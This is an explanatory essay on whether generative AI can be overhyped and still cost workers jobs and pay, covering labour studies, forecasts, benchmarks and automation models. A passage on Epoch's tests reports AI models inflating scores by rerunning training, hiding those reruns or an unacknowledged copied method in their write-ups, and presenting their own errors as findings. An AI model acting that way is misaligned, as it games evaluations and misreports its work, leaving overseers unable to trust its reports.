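# Can AI Be Overhyped and Still Cost Workers Jobs and Pay?

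## What do the two claims say, and how could both be true?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have argued about how generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code on request) is affecting work. One common claim is that AI companies, investors and journalists overstate what the technology can do and what it is worth. Another is that AI is already causing people to lose jobs or holding down their pay. People often treat these claims as contradictory, assuming that if AI is overrated, workers should be safe.

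Part of the confusion comes from who makes the forecasts. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He has warned that within five years AI could eliminate half of junior office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%, as Matt Robinson recounts in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* Amodei has since walked that prediction back, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*. A forecast of this kind is both a warning to workers and a pitch to investors. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that no company can justify billions in funding by promising that people will work 20% faster, but that a promise to upend the world's workforce might do it.

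### What counts as hype, and what counts as harm

Hype is a claim about what AI can do, earn or replace, or how soon, that goes beyond the evidence available at the time. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about another. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a Toronto conference that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they did within five or perhaps ten years. Robinson judges that Hinton was not wrong about the technology, and the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared. But he was wrong about the jobs, as demand for radiologists has risen, partly because the population is ageing, and the college calls the shortage a crisis. Reading a scan is one task in a job that also involves checking the patient's history,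 deciding what is urgent and signing the report.

How capable AI is depends on whether we mean its test scores or its realised capability, which is what it does reliably in a firm's real work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites the rise in AI performance on software engineering benchmarks from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024 as a sign of rapid progress. How much of that progress a firm can use depends on its own software, customers and staff.

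Harm to workers also takes more than one form. Displacement is work moving from people to machines, through layoffs or jobs that employers never fill. Wage depression is pay lower than it would have been without AI, even if pay is still rising. Both definitions compare the present with a world without AI, which nobody can observe, so a rise or fall in employment or pay doesn't by itself show whether AI has harmed workers.

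Brynjolfsson and colleagues, economists at Stanford, made such a comparison using records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the occupations where AI could do the most, and rose about 10% in other occupations. Had the first group kept pace, it would have had about 110 jobs in June 2026 for every 100 it started with. It had about 89, or 19% fewer. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, so a count of layoffs would miss it. The economists call the figure descriptive and do not say how much of the gap AI caused. They also found no widespread job displacement across the economy.

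### How researchers look for an effect

In these studies, exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption is a firm's purchase and use of an AI tool. Paralegals have high exposure even at offices that have not adopted AI.

AI adoption is hard to measure. Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research collected the main estimates in July 2026 for the institute's *What is really happening to jobs?*. The US Census Bureau puts the share of firms using AI at about 20%. In a national household survey, over 40% of employed people said they use it at work. Ramp, an expense-management company, finds that more than half of its clients pay for AI, though its clients lean towards technology.

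To estimate the effect of AI exposure or adoption, researchers usually use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in an unaffected group from the change in an affected group. In a simple example from SIEPR, the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed fifth. The difference is −0.08 points, which suggests that the whole job market softened, though one might have blamed AI after looking only at the exposed group.

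The method assumes that without AI the two groups would have moved in parallel. A persistent concern is that interest rates affected them differently. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and two papers that the SIEPR authors discuss found that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall after that but before ChatGPT was released. If higher borrowing costs hurt software firms more than restaurants, a comparison that doesn't account for this will attribute the effect of higher rates to AI.

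Edlich and Slok (2026), economists at the investment firm Apollo, applied the same subtraction to pay in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They measured exposure using logs of what people do with Claude, rather than estimates of what AI could do, and counted an occupation as highly exposed if the logs covered at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Across 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, real pay in the highly exposed ones fell about 6.5% behind the path of the rest after the 2023 break. That is the total gap between the years before and after the break, not an annual one. Only 11 of the 321 occupations were highly exposed, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, so the result depends on very few cases.

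Edlich and Slok find no detectable effect on employment and conclude that firms are capturing the gains through pay rather than job cuts. But their estimate for jobs is nearly the same size as the one for wages and far less precise, with a margin of error that runs from roughly a fifth fewer jobs to a tenth more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the reverse pattern, with fewer young people in exposed jobs and no matching change in base pay. Someone who says that AI "hurts workers" could mean that it lowers pay or that it reduces employment, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

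### Four combinations

Whether AI is overhyped and whether it costs workers jobs and pay are separate questions, so there are four possible pairs of answers. Suppose the manager of a call centre with 100 agents is considering an AI assistant.

| | Workers no worse off than without AI | Workers worse off than without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The vendor's claim holds up** | The vendor promises 15% more calls per agent, and the tool delivers. Customers are calling more often, so the same 100 people answer more calls. | The tool delivers the same 15%, but the number of calls stays put. The centre now needs about 87 agents, and the manager does not replace the next 13 who leave. |
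| **The vendor's claim is hype** | The vendor promises that the tool will handle half of all calls. In a trial it handles a tenth, and the manager cancels the contract. | The vendor makes the same promise, and the manager dismisses 50 agents before any trial. The other 50 take the calls that the tool cannot handle. |

The 15% is realistic because it is the average gain researchers measured when a large call centre introduced an AI assistant, according to the SIEPR paper. In each row, the tool is the same on the left and the right. The outcomes differ because of demand for calls in the top row and the manager's timing in the bottom row. Workers can also be harmed without losing their jobs. A manager who keeps all 100 agents but brings up the tool whenever someone asks for a raise may end up paying them less.

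### Why neither claim settles the other

Overhyped AI can still lead to job losses, because employers have to decide whether to replace workers before they know how well a tool will perform. The argument that jobs are safe because AI is hype assumes that employers replace people only when a machine can do the work. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and a tool costs $10,000, including set-up. The employer expects to spend another $20,000 on checking the tool's output and repairing its mistakes, so replacing the worker looks like a saving of $20,000. If checking and repairs actually cost $38,000, the saving shrinks to $2,000. If they cost $45,000, the employer loses $5,000. The worker has lost the job in all three cases. The tool's actual ability affects this calculation only through the cost of checking and repairs, which the employer has to guess in advance.

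Other pressures also affect the guess. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told KQED that fear of missing out drives AI hype, because managers expect competitors to race ahead if they hold back. The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports a survey of 604 chief executives by the consultancy BCG, in which half believed that keeping their own job depended on getting AI right by 2026. Costs can have the opposite effect. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School argued in Fortune (2026) that the biggest expense is the time and energy it takes to configure AI for a particular organisation and keep it up to date. Firms pay most of that up front, while any saving on staff comes much later, so even a tool that works well may not replace any workers.

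Despite these pressures, nearly two thirds of managers surveyed for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years, whether of entry-level or experienced staff. Expectations of less hiring were more common for entry-level staff and especially pronounced at large firms.

Job cuts don't prove the claims true either, because companies cut staff for many reasons and can choose which one to announce. *500,000 tech workers have been laid off since ChatGPT was released* (Dash, 2026) argues that bots have not taken over those workers' jobs, and that executives used AI as an excuse for cuts they had long wanted. Blaming AI for job cuts that have another cause is usually called AI washing. The SIEPR paper is also somewhat sceptical and points to pandemic over-hiring. It adds that some firms appear to be cutting staff to free up cash for AI investment,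 in which case workers lose their jobs because of AI even though no AI does their work.

Capable AI does not guarantee lost jobs either. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) chose software engineering as their test because AI is furthest along there and adoption has been exceptionally fast. They conclude that the evidence is already enough to reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI reaches some threshold of ability.

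So a weak or overrated technology can still harm workers, in three main ways. So-so automation is just good enough to replace workers but raises productivity very little, as in the $2,000 saving above. A threat effect is a fall in pay that happens because workers who think a machine could replace them settle for less. An anticipatory cut is a layoff or hiring freeze that an employer makes now because of what they expect AI to do later.

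### Who argues what

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights activist, made the best-known statement of the joint claim. In March 2025, while Elon Musk was cutting the US federal workforce, Doctorow wrote in Pluralistic's *AI can't do your job* that "an AI salesman can convince your boss" to fire you anyway and install a chatbot that fails at the work. His main example is again radiology. Vendors publicly describe software that gives the radiologist a second opinion, with the hospital spending more to make fewer mistakes. Doctorow thinks investors are instead counting on the hospital to fire all but one radiologist, who checks the machine's judgments at speed and takes the blame for its errors.

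In *The Reverse-Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), the University of Washington's page for a lecture that December, Doctorow also warned fellow critics that anyone who confuses an AI that can do the job with an AI that a salesman can sell is helping the salesman. By mid-2026, Doctorow considered the question of whether AI can do your job a "blind alley", according to the introduction to *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (Doctorow, 2026).

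"AI can't do your job" is too sweeping a description of current systems, which do much of some people's jobs. But Doctorow's argument doesn't require it to be true. It requires only that some employers overestimate what AI can do.

In *AI is Already Disempowering Workers Through Hype*, Anne Lutz Fernandez focuses instead on workers' beliefs, arguing that frightening forecasts from chief executives prepare people to accept worse terms. The main evidence is a MarketWatch survey in which almost two thirds of respondents said they would take a pay cut to stay employed during mass layoffs, and 53% said they would accept extra duties for no extra pay. Because the question was hypothetical, the answers suggest that fear could lower pay but don't show whether it has.

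Emily Bender, a linguist who wrote *The AI Con* with Hanna, told the podcast All Tomorrows that the claims about the technology are fake and "the harms are real". Hanna told Tech Policy Press that AI will not take your job but will make it worse, which is a complaint about working conditions more than employment or pay. Tsipursky (2026), a consultant on workplace AI, says the immediate danger is that executives may start acting as if AI were ready to replace people.

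The SIEPR authors draw a milder version of the joint claim from the data. They find little evidence of an AI "jobs apocalypse" and think the effect on total employment is likely to be small. They also think AI may be part of the reason unemployment among new graduates rose 1.6 points in three years, to 5.6% in early 2026.

Others agree that AI is overhyped but reject the claim that it is harming workers. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh*, finds no evidence that generative AI is replacing large numbers of knowledge workers, or that it could. Scherer's main objection to the Stanford payroll study is timing. Employment of the youngest software developers began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, as the whole labour market was cooling from a peak. That is a fair objection to blaming AI for the start of the decline, but it does less to explain why the gap that Brynjolfsson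 and colleagues track kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Fortune (2026) reported in February that researchers at the Yale Budget Lab also saw stability rather than major disruption, but they were looking at the whole economy, where a squeeze on a few million young workers might not show up.

Robinson reports that Elon Musk, who believes in the technology, predicts that in a benign future "probably none of us will have a job". The Washington Examiner's *The AI ‘job apocalypse’ that never came* is more optimistic about jobs. It cites research by the investment company Vanguard in which jobs and real wages grew faster from 2023 to 2025 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Edlich and Slok, using a different measure of exposure, found the opposite for pay.

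The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, disputes the framing. Its paper *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* traces slow wage growth to policy choices that left employers with far more power than typical workers, and says that AI has little to do with it and often serves as a distraction. On that view, whether a call-centre agent misses out on a raise because of a chatbot depends less on the chatbot than on whether the agent can afford to refuse the employer's offer.

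## In what sense is AI overhyped at the end of 2026?

Someone who calls AI overhyped could be doubting its raw ability, its reliability in ordinary work, the financial return to firms or the speed at which jobs will disappear. At the end of 2026 the evidence is different for each. A vendor who promises a call-centre manager that a chatbot will handle half of all calls is making claims about all four. The software must be able to answer callers' questions, keep doing so with the company's own customers and records, and save more than the contract costs. If the manager is going to plan staffing around the tool, all of this must also happen by a certain date.

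### Raw ability

AI can now clearly do a great deal. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. A computer has checked every step.

Programming is closer to the work that most firms pay for. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, records or estimates how long human experts take to complete each of a large set of software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks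 that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, estimates that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes MirrorCode, a test of long programming projects that METR built with the research group Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 in computing costs to finish a project that METR and Epoch think would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. In July, AI systems still could not finish the hardest projects.

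Time horizons are a rough measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated them for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to five hours, though both grew tenfold. This makes an older part of METR's curve look too steep, but all the gains of 2026 came at longer horizons. Estimates of long horizons are also uncertain because there are too few long tasks to test them on. Cotra notes that when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

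### Reliability in ordinary work

METR's original tasks had a definite goal and an answer that a program could check, and much paid work has neither. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October, tested two leading models on a project that also lacked them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each tried to invent a better way to refine an AI model after its main training. Each had to do the whole project, from thinking of ideas to writing up the results, with 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen.

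On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models made their scores look better by repeating nearly identical training runs so that one might score well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

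Epoch then tried newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the published method without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started on the same method and gave up after several bad experiments. The models evidently had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

This was a single, very hard task. Few employees could invent a new training method either, so the result is weak evidence of whether AI can run a help desk. The inflated write-ups matter more for ordinary work, because an employer who can't trust a tool's report has to pay someone to check it.

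Epoch's other test was closer to everyday office work. Six models attempted 11 tasks of the kind Epoch's staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

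In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard expected of employees on eleven tasks at Epoch, a research organisation. That is a small sample, and human drafts get sent back too. The models are also improving. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

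AI companies see a similar gap in their own offices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, complete tasks delegated by researchers without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

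Coding agents' success rates vary widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring the training of a model, and 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for users. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once.

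METR has started to measure judgement directly, and presented its new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed tests of AI ability for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Models have still improved at designing tests. A year ago METR placed them "clearly below the bar", and it now places Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

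### How wide is the gap?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the companies' own figures to make the best case that AI's abilities are overstated. Extending METR's chart with scores from other benchmarks suggests that the best models in September 2026 can complete tasks of up to 26.7 hours 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length implied by OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length implied by Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam argues that benchmark builders leave out the messiness of real work because they need tasks a machine can mark, and that any forecast extending a benchmark trend leaves it out too.

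Some of that ratio comes from using an 80% success rate, since current AI is weakest at working dependably. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks. If METR's working week is the length of task that AI completes half the time, like its earlier figures, the gap at a 50% success rate is ten- to twentyfold. OpenAI also doesn't count a task as a success if a person had to step in, however briefly, and some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. Anthropic has published less detailed data, so outsiders can't tell whether its models do better. But even a tenfold gap is large enough to ruin a staffing plan that relies on the benchmark.

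Other people who follow AI closely think most of us still underrate it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra judged this forecast much too cautious and raised it to over 100 hours. Judging by METR's November figures, the January forecast was too low and the revised one looks too high, although the year is not quite over and METR has changed its tasks. Since a specialist seems to have missed in both directions within two months, people who last tried a chatbot in 2024 have little chance of correctly guessing what AI can do.

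Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, thinks the best models are "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He says their remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts. A manager who sees no such mistakes in a demonstration could easily conclude that the tool has no weaknesses. Mollick also notes that this definition of AGI excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

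AI that can't do a job alone may still greatly shorten it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for refining AI models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task. But if the amount of work stays the same, a tool that nearly halves the hours reduces the number of people needed, however much supervision it requires. The failure rates in Epoch's tests are therefore weaker evidence that workers are safe from AI than they might seem.

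### What firms earn from it

There is less evidence on financial return. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reviewed the research and found that most studies of AI in individual teams or firms report higher productivity, often in coding or customer service. One study found that AI slowed developers down, and another found that consultants did worse when they relied on it for tasks beyond its abilities. Because most firms do not yet use AI, these studies describe early adopters, and the firms that have held back may have less to gain.

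Higher productivity also doesn't guarantee profit, because the tools cost money. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models, and its researchers do unusually valuable work, but a call centre couldn't spend anything like that much on each worker.

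In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say that Fable 5.2, the most capable Claude model, is already not worth its price for many tasks. They deliberately left government and real estate out of their benchmark and concentrated on fields such as chip design, finance and law, where they expect the best models to matter most. Their enthusiasm for AI in those fields makes their admission about other work more convincing.

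Still, $251 for weeks of programming is very cheap. Whether AI saves money often depends on how much it costs to check its work. Checking matters even in mathematics, where AI has been most impressive. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others. A company that sells legal advice or repairs boilers has no proof-checker and may not find out about a mistake until a customer complains. The cost of checking work and fixing mistakes may be one reason why many executives report little effect from AI so far, and why some firms have had poor returns from cutting staff to make way for it.

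### How fast jobs were supposed to go

Forecasts about jobs usually come with dates, so readers can compare them with what happened. In early 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. The table lists his forecast with three others.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Window | Position in December 2026 |
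|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Software will read scans better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | Five, perhaps ten years | Closed. Demand for radiologists has risen |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | One to five years | Open until May 2030 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, early 2026 | AI will automate most white-collar tasks | 12 to 18 months | Open until about the summer of 2027 |
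| Goldman Sachs, November 2026 | Low hiring and few layoffs for one more year, then a larger effect from AI | From about 2028 | Open |

The early end of Amodei's window passed in May 2026 with no sign of such a change. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026). *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit had fallen to 195,000 earlier that month, a level Goldman Sachs called the lowest since the series began. Entry-level work has also fallen by well under half, even if AI caused all of the 19% gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers in exposed occupations.

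US unemployment could reach 10% by May 2030. It rose from 5% to 10% in under two years after the end of 2007, but that took a financial crisis. Amodei has since talked about the Jevons paradox, the idea that when something becomes cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that total use goes up. He suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will work on the remaining 10%. That would be very different from mass unemployment, though he has not given a date for it.

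Suleyman's forecast is harder to compare with labour statistics because it concerns tasks, and it could come true without any rise in unemployment if people moved on to other tasks. Evidence on reliability is a better test, and it suggests the forecast is unlikely to come true in time. The best models Epoch tested in November still failed its ordinary office tasks, and OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its own researchers gave them.

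Richard Hanania, a political writer whose essay Lichtenberg summarises, takes the low numbers as a sign that AI's effects will stay modest. He notes that world economic growth averaged 2.9% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 3.2% from 2010 to 2019. He thinks this is partly because middle managers may want to keep staff whom AI could replace, for example to have someone to boss around or to share the blame. Doctorow has almost the opposite worry, that bosses fire people too soon. Hanania's explanation is speculative, but it fits the current combination of few layoffs and slow hiring.

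Arvind Narayanan's simpler explanation is that people spend less time on the core task and more on checking and supervising. Epoch's results support this view for now, but it may stop holding if people need to do less checking as models become more reliable.

Goldman's economists, by contrast, think the layoffs are only delayed. In October 2025 they predicted that AI's full effect on jobs might not appear until a recession. They point out that the share of Americans in clerical and other routine jobs fell in steps between the early 1980s and 2020, each during a recession, and never recovered. Joseph Briggs of Goldman estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers. This is a serious argument, because firms often put off painful changes while business is good. But Goldman does not forecast a recession in 2027, so the theory may go untested for years. When a recession does come,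 firms will be cutting jobs for many reasons, and it will be hard to tell which cuts are due to AI.

Brookings gives another reason not to read too much into three years of little visible disruption. Earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data, because firms had to reorganise before they could use them fully. The mix of occupations in the US has been changing at about the same pace as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. This is evidence against sudden upheaval, but it doesn't show how far the change will eventually go.

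### Which overstatements the evidence supports

The case that AI is overhyped is strongest for claims about speed. Hinton's ten years have ended, the early part of Amodei's window has passed without the predicted losses, and Suleyman's forecast runs until about the summer of 2027. Coming true later would not fully vindicate these forecasts. When Amodei made his in May 2025, for example, very little evidence pointed to unemployment of 10% within five years, so even if it happens by 2030, he will have been right on weak grounds.

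Claims about AI's reliability are overstated when people treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that AI can do unsupervised. Vendors' promises of help with a well-defined task are less overstated. OpenAI's success rates have also doubled since March, so last year's failures may be a poor guide to next year's tools. The evidence supports large financial returns for some firms and some tasks, but anyone who promises them to the average firm is guessing. Some people still exaggerate AI's raw ability, but a flat denial that it can do difficult intellectual work is now further from the evidence than most of what vendors say about that ability.

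## How can a tool that saves firms little still cost workers jobs?

With so-so automation, the worker loses the job even though the firm saves very little. Large savings let firms cut prices and expand, which creates work for people elsewhere, but savings this small create hardly any.

### The task model

The term "so-so automation" comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who published a model of automation in 2018 that many economists now use. In their model, production is a list of tasks. In a call centre, these might be resetting passwords, explaining bills and calming angry customers. People can do every task, machines can do some, and firms give each task to whichever costs less. Automation means machines become able to do a task that only people could do before.

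When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it have to compete for the remaining work, which pushes pay down. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. The productivity effect works in the other direction. As costs fall, firms sell more and need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. If chatbots made support so cheap that companies offered it to customers who used to get none, call centres might hire more people for the difficult calls. Over time firms may also invent new tasks for people, such as checking a chatbot's answers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in the past it has made up for much of the work that machines took over.

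The displacement effect is the same for any machine that takes over a given task, but the productivity effect depends on how much the machine saves the firm.

### How cheap the machine has to be

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) uses a simple version of the model, known as Cobb-Douglas, in which every task receives the same share of spending. If machines do 40% of the tasks, their owners get 40% of all income and workers get 60%. Automating one more percentage point of tasks cuts the workers' share from 60% to 59%, a loss of about 1.7%, which is called the displacement effect. The wage falls unless total output grows enough to make up for this loss.

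Call the share of tasks done by machines I, and let w/r be the cost of a person relative to a machine for the same task. If the number of workers and the stock of machines stay the same, then

proportional change in the wage = [ln(w/r) − 1/(1 − I)] × rise in I

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first term in the brackets is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect.

Suppose a person costs $50,000 a year and a machine that does the same work costs $45,000. The logarithm of 50/45 is about 0.105, and 1/(1 − 0.4) is about 1.667. Subtracting the second from the first gives about −1.56, so automating one more percentage point of tasks lowers wages by about 1.6%. If the machine costs $5,000, the logarithm is about 2.303, and wages rise by about 0.6%. The table includes two more cases and the effect on wages after firms have had time to build more machines.

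| Yearly cost of a machine that replaces a $50,000 worker | Output at first | Wage at first | Wage after the stock of machines has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55,000 (the employer misjudged the cost) | −0.1% | −1.8% | −0.2% |
| $45,000 | +0.1% | −1.6% | +0.2% |
| $25,000 | +0.7% | −1.0% | +1.2% |
| $5,000 | +2.3% | +0.6% | +3.8% |

A less impressive machine can therefore be worse for workers than a better one. At first, wages rise only if the machine costs less than about $9,400, under a fifth of what the person costs. But a competitive firm will buy it at $45,000, so firms tend to adopt a gradually improving technology when it does workers the least good.

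If the price of the same machine later falls from $45,000 to $5,000, wages rise by about 2.2%, which more than makes up for the original loss. Rapid AI progress in 2026 helps workers in this way if it makes tools cheaper or better at tasks that machines have already taken over. If it mostly lets tools take over new tasks at a small saving, the displacement effect starts again.

The first row of the table is a case of hype, where employers expect to save money but lose it instead, and both wages and output fall. This can last only as long as employers haven't noticed the loss or find it too awkward to reverse the decision.

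The formula assumes that everyone keeps working and only wages adjust. But employers rarely cut pay, so employment may fall instead. In the same model, if wages did not fall at all, the $45,000 machine would reduce employment by about 3.9% at first. That is an extreme case, but it shows how a tool that raises output by a tenth of a percent could put many people out of work.

Unlike the machine in this model, many AI tools need human checking that makes up a large part of their cost. If a firm pays $10,000 for a chatbot and $35,000 for people to correct it, most of the $45,000 still goes to workers, and wages across the economy fall by less than the table shows. But the agent who lost the job may not get the checking work, which may pay less than the old job.

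### What happens after the first shock

The early loss is so large partly because the same stock of machines has to cover more tasks, which makes machines scarce and profitable. Owners then build more machines until the return on each falls back to its old level. By then, the whole cost saving has gone to workers. A $45,000 machine saves almost nothing, so wages end up about 0.2% higher than they began.

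Fornaro and Wolf simulate this process for an economy in which machines go from doing 40% of tasks to 43%. Their numbers imply that a machine is about 23% cheaper than a person. Even when the central bank keeps everyone employed, workers' consumption drops at first because the productivity gains are small. Eventually output is 10% higher, and workers earn about 4.5% more even though their share of output falls from 60% to 57%. The simulation assumes that firms can add machines quickly at no extra cost, so a real recovery might take longer.

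Some models predict worse long-run outcomes for wages. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) studies AI that improves as it accumulates data. When tasks complement each other, so that more of one creates a need for more of another, cheap AI output raises demand for the tasks that people still do. This may help wages for a while, but doing more of those tasks also produces the data that AI needs to learn them. Wages eventually stop growing, even though the economy keeps adding capital. The paper notes that Restrepo found similar stagnation in 2025 in a model where AI does not learn in this way. Stagnation is better than decline, but much worse than the outcome in the last column of the table.

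New tasks could make the outcome better than the formula predicts, but their number is hard to forecast. In 2022, for example, few people would have listed checking chatbot answers as a job.

The formula also gives only an average wage, and workers whose tasks disappear usually do worse than others. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, followed about 333,000 workers in Dutch industry from 2009 to 2020. After a firm adopted robots, hourly pay fell about 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots could do, such as routine manual work, and rose about 3.4% for the rest. The first group also worked fewer hours and were less likely to stay employed.

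Part of that gap existed before the robots arrived, because firms that bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential, especially in jobs that robots couldn't do. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each worker's pay with that worker's earlier pay, the effects shrank to −1% and +1.5%. These smaller figures are better estimates of how robots affected a given worker's pay. Generative AI may affect different people than robots did, but the study helps explain how a technology can raise average pay and still leave the workers it replaces worse off.

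Counting jobs only at the firms that adopt a technology can also mislead. Dutch firms that bought robots increased employment by about 4% compared with similar firms, while employment fell at their competitors. Automation can therefore create jobs at the companies that adopt it even if the industry as a whole employs fewer people.

### When every firm automates at once

The firms in these examples gain slightly from automation. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competing firms can each have good reason to automate and still all end up with lower profits, because the workers they dismiss are also customers.

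Suppose seven firms in an industry can each replace $50,000 workers with a $45,000 tool. Suppose also, as in the paper's illustrative numbers, that a dismissed worker makes up 30% of the lost income through a new job or benefits, and that workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each dismissal then costs the industry $17,500 in sales. The firm that dismisses the worker loses only a seventh of this, or $2,500, and its rivals lose the other $15,000. The firm still replaces the worker, because the $5,000 it saves is more than its own share of the lost sales.

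Its rivals do the same. When they have all finished, each firm has saved $5,000 per worker replaced but lost $17,500 in sales, so it is $12,500 worse off. A firm that refused to automate would do even worse, because its rivals' dismissals would still reduce its sales and it would save nothing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by automating whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if none did. A monopolist would keep the worker because it would bear the full $17,500 loss.

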